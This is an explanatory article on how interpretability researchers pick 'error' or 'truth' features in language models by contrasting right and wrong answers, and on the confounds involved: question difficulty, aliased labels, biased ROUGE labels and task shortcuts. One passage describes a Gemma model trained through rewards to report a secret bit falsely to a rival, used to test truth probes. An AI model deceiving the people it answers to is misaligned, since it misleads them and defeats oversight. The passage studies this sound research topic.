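# Confounds in selecting internal features by contrasting correct and incorrect outputs

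## How are internal features chosen by comparing right and wrong answers, and what can go wrong?

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent outputs that are false or that the accompanying text or image does not support. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside these models, want to find the internal causes of these errors. Many start with a correctness contrast, in which they run a model on a large set of questions, sort its answers into right and wrong, and search for internal quantities that differ between the two groups. The quantities that differ most become candidate "error features" or "truth features", which might help flag doubtful answers or even prevent them.

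Wrong answers tend to come from harder questions and concern less familiar names than right answers do, and they often differ in length. A feature that responds to difficulty, familiarity or length will differ between the two groups even if it plays no part in producing the errors. Statisticians call a variable that influences both the feature and the error a confounder. A feature that accompanies errors without producing them is a correlate.

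### What researchers measure inside a model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its activation, which the next layer updates. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, this list has 4,096 numbers. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it.

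A feature is any internal quantity that a researcher can measure and single out. The simplest is a neuron, a unit that outputs one number. Another is the output of an attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A feature can also be a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each entry in the activation. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the products gives the activation's position along that direction.

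Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeat a well-known example of a neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, web requests and Korean text. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull such mixtures apart. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active units at a time. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, write it as

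$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the amount of activity in $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, which adds its own direction to the rebuilt activation when it is active. The autoencoder for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 latents. It learns them without labels, and people name them afterwards.

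A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from activations. A linear probe amounts to a direction plus a threshold. Researchers usually grade probes and single features by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting one half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{pos}} > s_{\text{neg}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{pos}} = s_{\text{neg}})$$

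A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a perfect ranking the wrong way round.

The methods so far only observe the model. To intervene, researchers use steering or ablation. Steering replaces the activation $x$ with $x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The added vector can be large. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used values of $\alpha$ that made it about twice as long as a typical activation. Ablation removes the feature or fixes its value. Patel and colleagues ablate a latent by encoding the activation, setting the latent to zero, decoding again, and adding only the resulting change in the decoded output to the original activation. This preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

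### The selection recipe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. On topics absent from its training data, the network averaged 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a single direction that separates true from false statements. They warned that earlier probes might have found features that merely correlate with truth in the training data.

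Current work mostly starts from a model's own answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, for example, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) put questions from ten datasets to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and let the models answer freely. They compared each answer with a reference and labeled it 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. They dropped refusals, which matters because a study that counts refusals as wrong will also pick up features related to refusing.

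The researcher next chooses which layer and token to read. Each answer yields an activation at every layer and token, and the result depends heavily on this choice. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Orgad and colleagues' probes for Mistral-7b-instruct reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the last token of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the response, and 0.85 at the tokens of the answer itself (such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut). The researchers chose the layer by its performance on validation data.

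Then the researcher ranks the features. The plainest method is the difference in means. If $x_i$ is the activation for answer $i$, and $n_{\text{wrong}}$ and $n_{\text{right}}$ count the answers in each group, then

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}} x_i$$

The vector $\theta$ is a candidate "error direction", and its largest entries correspond to the neurons that differ most between right and wrong answers. The same formula can also rank latents. The alternative is to train a probe and rank features by the size of their weights. The two methods can disagree. Marks and Tegmark show that logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, tilts its direction away from other features that overlap with the one of interest, so the direction that classifies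 best may not be the one the model uses to represent the concept.

Tahimic and Cheng scored SAE latents in two further ways, using programs written by Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. The t-statistic is the difference in means divided by its standard error. The separation score is the share of wrong programs on which a latent is active minus the share of right ones. On the same programs, the best sign of incorrect code was a latent at layer 19 by t-statistic but one at layer 25 by separation score.

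Last, researchers name the selected latent, usually after looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. Tahimic and Cheng's layer-19 latent promotes "None" and similar markers of a missing value, and assorted foreign words. Their layer-25 latent promotes variants of "eight", and steering with it made the model repeat the digit 8. Both had been selected as "incorrect" latents. The layer-19 latent flagged 98.5% of the faulty programs, which a latent can do by flagging nearly every program, and its AUROC was only about 0.6. Ferrando and colleagues were more careful in naming a latent they had selected in much the same way, by contrasting correct and mistaken answers about films, cities and songs. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, and in ordinary text it was active on phrases such as a statement that a fire's cause remained under investigation. They called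 it "unknown", which describes what activates it without claiming what it does.

### Predicting, producing and correcting an error

A name like "error feature" combines three claims: that the feature predicts errors, that it helps produce them, and that changing it would correct them. Comparing right and wrong answers tests only the first.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims by the evidence they need, following Judea Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual. A successful probe establishes an association, which a confounder could fully explain, but does not show that the model's later computations use the information. An intervention that changes the output shows that the feature has an effect under the conditions of the test. The claim that a particular answer would have been right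 without the feature is counterfactual, and needs further assumptions about what else stays fixed. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They were coding verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely, so the figure measures wording more than false results.

In practice, one of the three claims can be true while another is false. Patel and colleagues found latents in Llama-3.1-8B that were significantly more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. They then suppressed 137 of these one at a time. Accuracy hardly changed for 68% of them, and the average change was −0.03%. These latents predict errors but, judging by this test, do not cause them. The test is limited because it suppressed each latent alone and only at the final token, so it could miss a group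 of latents that compensate for one another.

A feature can also affect outputs but be of little use for correcting them. When Tahimic and Cheng steered with the latent most exclusive to correct code, they repaired 4.04% of the faulty programs but broke 14.66% of the working ones.

Successful steering also doesn't prove that a direction has been named correctly. Marks and Tegmark built one direction by contrasting likely and unlikely last words in text that had nothing to do with facts. Adding it in LLaMA-2-13B moved the model's true-or-false verdicts on false statements 70% of the way to the verdicts it gives on true ones. A direction built from true and false statements about cities moved them 77% of the way. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because the true statements in their test set, which concerned Spanish vocabulary, were nearly always also the probable ones. Joshi and colleagues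 call what steering finds a "control handle", and a handle on probability can change the same verdicts as a handle on truth.

### A common cause: easy and hard questions

The simplest way for a correlate to rank first is to share a cause with the wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions, 90% of them correctly, and 1,000 hard ones, 30% of them correctly. Suppose also that a feature equals 1 on every hard question and 0 on every easy one, whether or not the model answers correctly.

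| Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Hard | 300 | 700 | 1 |
| All | 1,200 | 800 | |

Of the 800 wrong answers, 700 are to hard questions, so the feature's mean on wrong answers is 700/800 = 0.875. Its mean on right answers is 300/1,200 = 0.25. The difference in means is 0.625, which is large for a feature that ranges from 0 to 1.

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn wrong answer scores higher than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counted as half. The wrong answer scores higher when it comes from a hard question and the right one comes from an easy question, which happens with probability 0.875 × 0.75 ≈ 0.656. They tie when both questions are hard (0.875 × 0.25 ≈ 0.219) or both are easy (0.125 × 0.75 ≈ 0.094). The AUROC is therefore 0.656 + 0.156 ≈ 0.81, which might well be higher than that of a published error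 detector.

Among the hard questions, every answer has a score of 1, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5. The answers to the easy questions also tie with one another, so their AUROC is also 0.5. The feature therefore can't separate right answers from wrong ones among questions of equal difficulty.

No step in this procedure detects the problem. Testing on new questions from the same mixture gives 0.81 again, and a larger sample only makes that estimate more precise. The problem appears when the mixture changes. If a user asks only hard questions, for example, the detector flags every answer.

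The feature doesn't help predict errors once the difficulty of the question is known, but it could still contribute to them. Difficulty has to affect the answer through something inside the model, which could be this feature. Ferrando and colleagues describe a plausible case. They found a latent that is active on names the model does not recognise. When they added it to prompts about familiar names, the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attended to the name less. An unfamiliar name could thus activate a "cannot recall this" feature, which could weaken recall and lead to an error. In the chat version of the model, adding the latent mostly produced refusals, so failed recall need not lead to a wrong answer.

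A feature on such a path mediates the effect of difficulty on error, and it would produce exactly the table above. A researcher who treats difficulty as a nuisance and removes its influence would discard this feature along with the useless ones. Telling the cases apart requires changing the feature, for example by setting it to 0 on the hard questions. If the feature was only a correlate, accuracy stays at 30%. If it was suppressing facts that the model has stored, accuracy should rise. Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the feature is only a correlate, though, because the feature may be part of the path while the facts were never in the training data, and removing it cannot supply them.

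### Labels that coincide

The data in the invented example include 100 wrong answers to easy questions and 300 right answers to hard ones. In these conflict cases, difficulty and correctness disagree, so a researcher can discover the problem by sorting the same data differently. If every easy question were answered correctly and every hard one incorrectly, the two labels would be aliased, and no analysis of the data could settle whether a probe had learned difficulty or correctness.

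In real benchmarks, correctness can nearly coincide with another property of the questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) considers a test that mixes easy questions about events before a model's training cutoff with questions about events after it. The model gets the older events right and cannot know the newer ones, so "correct" and "before the cutoff" become nearly the same label. A probe for correctness may then detect little more than whether the question mentions 2025. To separate the two labels, the paper adds obscure questions from before the cutoff, which the model gets wrong even though the facts were probably in its training data.

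In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls it perfect aliasing when two labels agree on all the fitting data, and demonstrates the consequences with a game in which a model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same with an ally and opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally conversations gets identical labels whichever of the two it is meant to detect. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival conversations, which means it ranked them almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score did not mean that the true bit had vanished from the model. The second probe also had about twice as many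 training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain.

### Features that depend on the finished answer

A model produces text one token at a time, and an activation cannot affect earlier tokens. If a researcher reads the activation at the last token of "Hartford", the model has already chosen "Hartford". A feature found there may accurately indicate whether the answer is correct, but its activation at that token cannot have caused the model to choose the answer.

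Azaria and Mitchell's classifier works on complete statements, and they point out that recognising a false statement afterwards does not keep a model from producing it. Their example is a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". Each word is a likely continuation of the ones before, but by then hardly any true endings remain, and GPT-4 completed the sentence with a falsehood. The model erred by committing early to a common word, so a feature that responds to the falsehood at the full stop comes too late to explain the error.

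*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) offers evidence that some confidence signals are of this evaluative kind. A probe's score on the model's internal confidence signal correlated at 0.91 with the model's later verdict on its own answer, but only at 0.21 with the probability the model gave the answer when producing it. The probe also weakly predicted which errors the model could fix on a second attempt (AUROC 0.614). These results suggest that the signal is useful for catching errors but unlikely to cause them.

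Reading the activation before the answer begins avoids this problem but creates another, because the activation then depends only on the prompt. If the same model answers the same question ten times, some right and some wrong, the activation at the last question token is identical every time. A feature at that position can therefore reflect how likely the model is to fail on the question, but not why one attempt failed and another succeeded. Orgad and colleagues criticise the position for this reason. Their score of 0.76 there is impressive, but a feature that tracks question difficulty would produce that kind of score too.

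### Faulty correctness labels

The labels can also be wrong. Often a program assigns them by comparing the words in an answer with those in a reference answer. One widely used measure, ROUGE-L, bases its score on the longest sequence of words the two share, and researchers commonly label an answer wrong if it scores below 0.3. If the reference answer is "Hartford", a model that replies "Hartford" scores 1. A model that replies "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" is also correct, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 2/7, or about 0.29, and is labeled wrong. With enough answers like that, a feature that tracks wordiness will look like one that tracks errors.

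*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the damage on three question-answering datasets. People judged 200 answers, deliberately including many on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed. The agreement score with the human verdicts was 0.723 for the language-model judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. The paper then evaluated existing hallucination detectors against labels from ROUGE and from the language-model judge. In the worst case, switching from ROUGE's labels to the judge's lowered the AUROC of a detector based on how improbable the model found its own answer from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, calculated relative to the lower score; relative to the original score, it is 31%. Most of the detector's advantage over chance disappeared. Simple measures of answer length did about as well as some of the elaborate methods.

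Many researchers have responded by having a language model label the answers. *DRIFT* (2026), which calls string matching unreliable, gives GPT-4o the question and the reference and has it judge the answer. Ferrando and colleagues used approximate string matching to separate known entities from unknown ones, and acknowledge that a lucky guess can put an entity in the wrong group.

Random mistakes in the labels would mostly blur the contrast and make real features harder to find. A bias shared by the labels and the score is worse because more data does not average out its effect. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that when the same factor, such as length, influences both a score and the correctness labels, the AUROC rankings shift systematically. Of the seven labelling methods they tested, language-model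 judges were the least biased by length. This is a good reason to prefer them, but they may still have other biases that a feature might share.

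## Do the chosen features detect errors or only hard questions?

One test is to try to predict whether the model will answer correctly from its activations at the last token of the question, before it starts answering. If this works, contrasting correct and incorrect outputs can select features that are related to the question but not to any particular mistake.

### Predicting success before the answer begins

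Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran this test on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activation at the question's last token, before the model answered, and then graded the answer. The models ran at temperature zero, always choosing the most probable next token, so each model gave only one answer per question. The researchers subtracted the mean activation for questions answered wrongly from the mean for questions answered correctly. They scored new questions by their position along the resulting direction, so a higher score predicts a correct answer.

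The researchers derived the direction from TriviaQA and tested it on other TriviaQA questions and five other datasets. Three of these each cover one narrow kind of fact: which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, or which country won a given Olympic gold medal. The other two are short sums, such as 5 plus 2, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems.

For comparison, the researchers trained a predictor that had no access to the answering model. Its only input was an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that a separate OpenAI model produces to summarise a text. Both predictors were trained only on TriviaQA. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

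| Test questions | Direction in activations | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Short sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only predictor beat the direction for five of the six models. The comparison slightly favors the predictor, because logistic regression usually fits better than a difference in means. On questions about people, cities and sums, though, the direction did much better than the predictor. The activations therefore contain information that carries over to new topics better than the wording of the question does.

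The highest and lowest scores fit a direction that tracks how well Mistral-7B recognises a name, though a few extreme examples can't settle the matter. Among the birth years that the model got right, the highest scores belonged to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers concerned A. A. Milne, whose birth the model placed in 1892 instead of 1882. Milne is a conflict case because he is famous but the answer is wrong, and the high score matches his fame.

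Refusals probably contribute to the contrast too. Some models replied "I don't know", and the researchers counted these replies as incorrect. These refusals lie further towards the low-scoring end of the direction than ordinary wrong answers, so part of the contrast is between attempting an answer and declining to.

The direction nearly fails on GSM8K, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate representations. But in their own results, a direction learned from trivia predicts success on short sums well, so the divide seems to lie between questions a model can answer at once and problems that take several steps. The activations still carry information about success on GSM8K, because a direction fitted to that dataset predicts it reasonably well. Directions fitted to the smaller datasets are mostly close to perpendicular to one another,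 and the researchers suggest that some capture cues specific to one dataset.

None of these scores can be specific to a particular wrong answer, because the activation would be the same on every attempt at the question. With only one answer per question, the experiment cannot distinguish "this answer is wrong" from "the model fails on this question", because both give the same label.

### What a high AUROC leaves open

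Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula. AUROC compares pairs made up of one right and one wrong answer. Some pairs share a question and the others do not, so the usual pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the two kinds:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the fraction of pairs that share a question. A score that depends only on the question gives both answers in such a pair the same value, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5. When each question has only one answer, $\lambda$ is zero, and the pooled AUROC measures only how well the score ranks questions.

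Collecting more answers hardly helps unless the researcher calculates the within-question part separately. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times and is right five times on each. There are 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, but only 100 × 25 = 2,500 of them share a question, so $\lambda$, the share of same-question pairs, is 1%. A feature that ranked every same-question pair perfectly and all other pairs at random would have a pooled AUROC of 0.505. A researcher screening features by pooled AUROC would discard it and keep the ones that track difficulty.

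Difficulty alone can produce scores as high as those of published probes. Bulut took 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems and predicted whether each solution was correct from the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. This predictor uses neither the text of the problem nor the solution, yet its AUROC was 0.873. Studies have reported values between 0.79 and 0.95 for probes of reasoning models.

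Bulut also reconstructed one of those probes, which predicts success from the first four tokens of a solution. The data contained 256 solutions to each of 128 problems, all from one 7-billion-parameter model. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published figure. The probe scored only 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527) on right and wrong solutions to the same problem, measured on the 22 problems that had enough of both. This within-problem score was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens into the solution.

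The probe had learned from pooled data, so it might have missed a within-problem signal that another probe could find. To check, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation and trained a new probe, which was at chance after four tokens and reached only 0.556 after 32. Probes fitted to single problems found a clear early signal in three of the 22 problems, all of which had few failures. In two of these, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. An early sign of failure can therefore exist, but it contributed almost nothing to the 0.849. The detailed test covers one model and one subject.

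### Shortcuts in the questions

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, list several properties of benchmark questions that make errors easy to predict. A question may have several correct answers when the reference gives only one. If the reference lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, an answer that names another of his fields is marked wrong. A model may also be strong in science and weak in history, so the subject of a question predicts the error. Questions with two options are easier to guess correctly than open ones.

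Finding every such shortcut by hand is impractical, so Seo and colleagues estimate their combined effect. They use sBERT, a 22.7-million-parameter network, to turn each question into a numerical summary, then train a classifier on these summaries to predict whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. sBERT is too small to store many facts and has no access to Llama's activations, so they attribute the classifier's success to the question. They call its score the Approximate Question-side Effect and subtract it from the score of a probe trained on Llama's activations just before the answer begins.

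The table shows the results of this subtraction for their AUROCs on three datasets. Mintaka and ParaRel ask for short factual answers, and Explain asks for longer ones. The test questions in the "new subjects" rows come from subject areas absent from training. Mintaka's "new subjects" row also excludes two-option questions.

| Dataset | Probe on Llama | Question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
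| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, new subjects | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| Explain | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

(The differences use unrounded scores. For the full Mintaka set, the paper prints 0.085, which does not match its own two AUROCs.)

The question-only classifier's margin over chance is 84% of the probe's on the full ParaRel set, 62% on Mintaka and 56% on Explain. Changing the subjects lowers the probe's AUROC on all three sets, most on ParaRel, where its high score evidently relied on differences in how well Llama does across subjects.

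The differences are rough estimates, because subtracting one AUROC from another assumes that the two sources of information add up, and they may not. The result also depends on how much the question-only classifier can extract from the text. A larger network than sBERT might extract more, and on TriviaQA the activations usually had no advantage over the OpenAI embeddings. Seo and colleagues call the remainder self-awareness. But the probe's input comes from before the answer, so the remainder is still a property of the question as this model processes it, such as whether the model recognises the name.

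Benchmarks can also contain much cruder shortcuts, such as the type of task. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined RAGTruth, a benchmark in which models must base their responses on material in the prompt and human annotators mark unsupported statements. It combines question answering, summarisation and writing prose from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses to the structured-data task, compared with 52% in question answering and 46% in summaries.

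The spurious property was the type of task, which is easy to detect because the structured-data prompts contain JSON, a format for storing records. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that labels every response to a structured-data prompt a hallucination and every other response sound. The rule's AUROC was 0.712, slightly above the 0.704 of the classifier that Azaria and Mitchell designed. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses attention and other internal measurements, scored 0.733 in one version and 0.746 in another.

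Within single tasks, the first version of ReDeEP scored 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395, worse than chance, on structured data. Most of its overall success came from telling the tasks apart. Linear probes scored 0.64 to 0.69 within each task, so they must have detected something besides the task.

Dubanowska and colleagues found that detectors trained on RAGTruth did not generalize to SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. A linear probe fell from 0.795 to 0.514, and a classifier using SAE latents fell from 0.711 to 0.485. We would expect such drops if the detectors relied on a task shortcut, but other differences between the datasets could also have caused them.

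### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Right and wrong answers to the same question share the prompt's difficulty, subject and format. Orgad and colleagues used this to test their probe by sampling 30 answers to each question and selecting the one the probe scored as most likely to be correct. A feature that tracked only the question would give all 30 the same score and do no better than a random pick. Selecting with the probe raised accuracy on trivia, mathematics and Winobias, a set of sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to.

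The gain depended on how the 30 answers were distributed. The probe added little on trivia questions that the model usually got right. It added 30 to 40 points in some groups where the model mostly gave one wrong answer, alternated between a right and a wrong one, or gave many different answers, so it was not just picking the model's most frequent answer. Some of the large gains are partly due to the comparison with a majority vote. When one wrong answer makes up at least half of the sample, a majority vote fails by definition, and almost any other method will look good by comparison. Random selection is a fairer baseline for those questions.

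This is good evidence that the answer tokens carry a signal beyond difficulty. Orgad and colleagues' comparison of token positions suggests how much those tokens add. For Llama-3-8b-instruct on trivia, the AUROC was 0.77 at the end of the question and 0.83 at the answer, so the question accounted for about four-fifths of the margin over chance. On mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.95, and the question accounted for about half. A feature found at the answer tokens of a trivia benchmark may therefore get most of its score from the question, even though those tokens also contain information about the answer.

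Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on activations from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and passes each token through the same layers four times. Its task was to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

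Across questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.683. A baseline that used the model's token probabilities and six facts about the question, such as the number of rules and the length of the proof, but no activations, scored 0.681. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109. On this evidence, the probe may have measured little besides difficulty.

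The within-question test gave a different result. In 73 pairs of answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, and the baseline did so 52% of the time. Kirin then checked what else differed between the answers. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner in 78% of cases. The probe ranked those pairs correctly 76% of the time and the remaining pairs 52% of the time.

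Holding the question constant removed difficulty as an explanation and revealed another candidate, haste. A feature that tracks haste might be part of the cause of the error, if the model goes wrong because it stops reasoning early, or might only accompany it. The information was also visible in the text, since a classifier based on which words appeared in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. The result may also be specific to this model and task. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on another version of the model, neither clearly different from chance.

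### Comparing questions of equal difficulty

Within-question tests take a lot of compute because they need many answers to each question, and they exclude every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. An alternative that takes less compute is to compare answers to different questions that are about equally hard.

In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply this test to XConf, a method for estimating how likely an answer is to be correct. XConf does not use activations, so its results are not direct evidence about internal features, but the test would work for any score. The method keeps a record of the model's past tasks, its stated confidence on each, and whether it succeeded. For a new task, XConf finds the 50 most similar entries and calculates how often the model was right. It then shows the model some of the record, asks for a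 revised confidence, and averages the two numbers.

To control for difficulty, Zhang and colleagues count how many of three other models solved the same task. This sorts the tasks into four groups: those solved by none, one, two or all three. They calculate an AUROC inside each group and combine the results, giving each group a weight equal to its number of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If group $g$ has $r_g$ right and $w_g$ wrong answers, then

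$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{stratified}} = \frac{\sum_g r_g\,w_g\,\text{AUROC}_g}{\sum_g r_g\,w_g}$$

This is the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one when both tasks have the same difficulty rating. A score that depended only on the rating would tie on every pair and get 0.5.

Across four models and nine benchmarks, XConf's mean AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.788 with the control, keeping on average 84% of its margin over chance. It stayed above chance in 35 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations. The mean AUROC of the models' own stated confidence fell from 0.765 to 0.736. The effect of the control varied greatly by benchmark. XConf fell from 0.865 to 0.722 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but only from 0.837 to 0.833 on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro.

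That would be strong evidence against a difficulty explanation if tasks in the same group were equally hard for the model under test. But results from three other models measure difficulty only coarsely. Even if two of the three models failed each of two tasks, one task may be easy for the model under test and the other nearly impossible. If a group contained equal numbers of the easy and hard questions from the invented example, which the model answers correctly 90% and 30% of the time, a feature that tracked only difficulty would still score 0.81 within that group.

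Models do differ in which questions are hard for them. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Using one model's success to predict another's is therefore informative, but the prediction is wrong on a fifth to a quarter of the questions. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that XConf's record captures how hard a question is for the particular model, which other models' records cannot supply. When they gave a model another model's record, the AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets.

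Ashuach and colleagues also tested whether a model's own activations predict its errors better than another model's activations do. They trained probes on activations at the end of the question to predict whether, for example, Llama would answer correctly, with some probes using Llama's activations and others using Qwen's or Gemma's. On the full test sets, the other models' activations generally did about as well, as one would expect if the probes mostly detected shared difficulty. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On these, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematics.

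The second test favours the model's own activations. If Qwen's activations contain a signal about Qwen's success, that signal is misleading about Llama's success on every question where the two models differ. The advantage on factual questions may therefore overstate how much private information a model's activations contain. The same bias makes the absence of any advantage in mathematics more convincing.

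The most direct measure of a question's difficulty for a model is the model's success rate over repeated attempts. Researchers would normally leave out the attempt being scored so that its result doesn't affect the measure, but Bulut points out that leaving it out makes the measure depend on that result. If a model gets five of ten attempts right, the success rate among the other nine is 4/9 for each right attempt and 5/9 for each wrong one. Within a question, every wrong answer therefore gets a higher success rate than every right one. Estimating difficulty from one batch of attempts and testing the feature on another avoids this dependence.

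## Do they track truth, or what the model recalls and believes?

A feature that still distinguishes correct from incorrect answers after every control for question difficulty may not represent truth. Correct answers usually draw on facts the model has stored, and the model usually endorses them when asked, so a feature that tracks recall or endorsement will also differ between correct and incorrect answers. To separate these possibilities, researchers examine errors that come from recall and answers that the model misjudges.

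### Errors that come from recall

If a model has stored nothing about a Brenda Johnston, it can only guess where she was born, and might answer "Portland". If it completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", it is probably drawing on a learned association, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the guess about Johnston an unassociated hallucination and the error about Obama an associated hallucination. They expected associated hallucinations to look like correct answers inside the model, since both draw on a learned association with the name.

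The researchers tested this on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To sort the errors, they blocked later tokens from attending to the name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They labeled an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

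Cheang and colleagues then followed the three groups through Llama's layers. At the name, activations had about the same length for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but were up to 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations. In the middle layers, attention carried much more information from the name to the end of the prompt for correct answers and associated hallucinations than for unassociated ones. By layer 25, activations at the end of the prompt varied widely among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each group (1 means the same direction). Among unassociated hallucinations, the similarity was still about 0.5, presumably because little information about the particular name had reached the end of the prompt.

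Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the attention result follows partly from their labelling, which defined associated hallucinations by their dependence on attention to the name. The labelling did not use the other two measurements, so they are better evidence that the model processes associated hallucinations much like correct answers.

They also tried to detect each type of error, using equal numbers of errors and correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

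| Measurement | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.48 | 0.87 |

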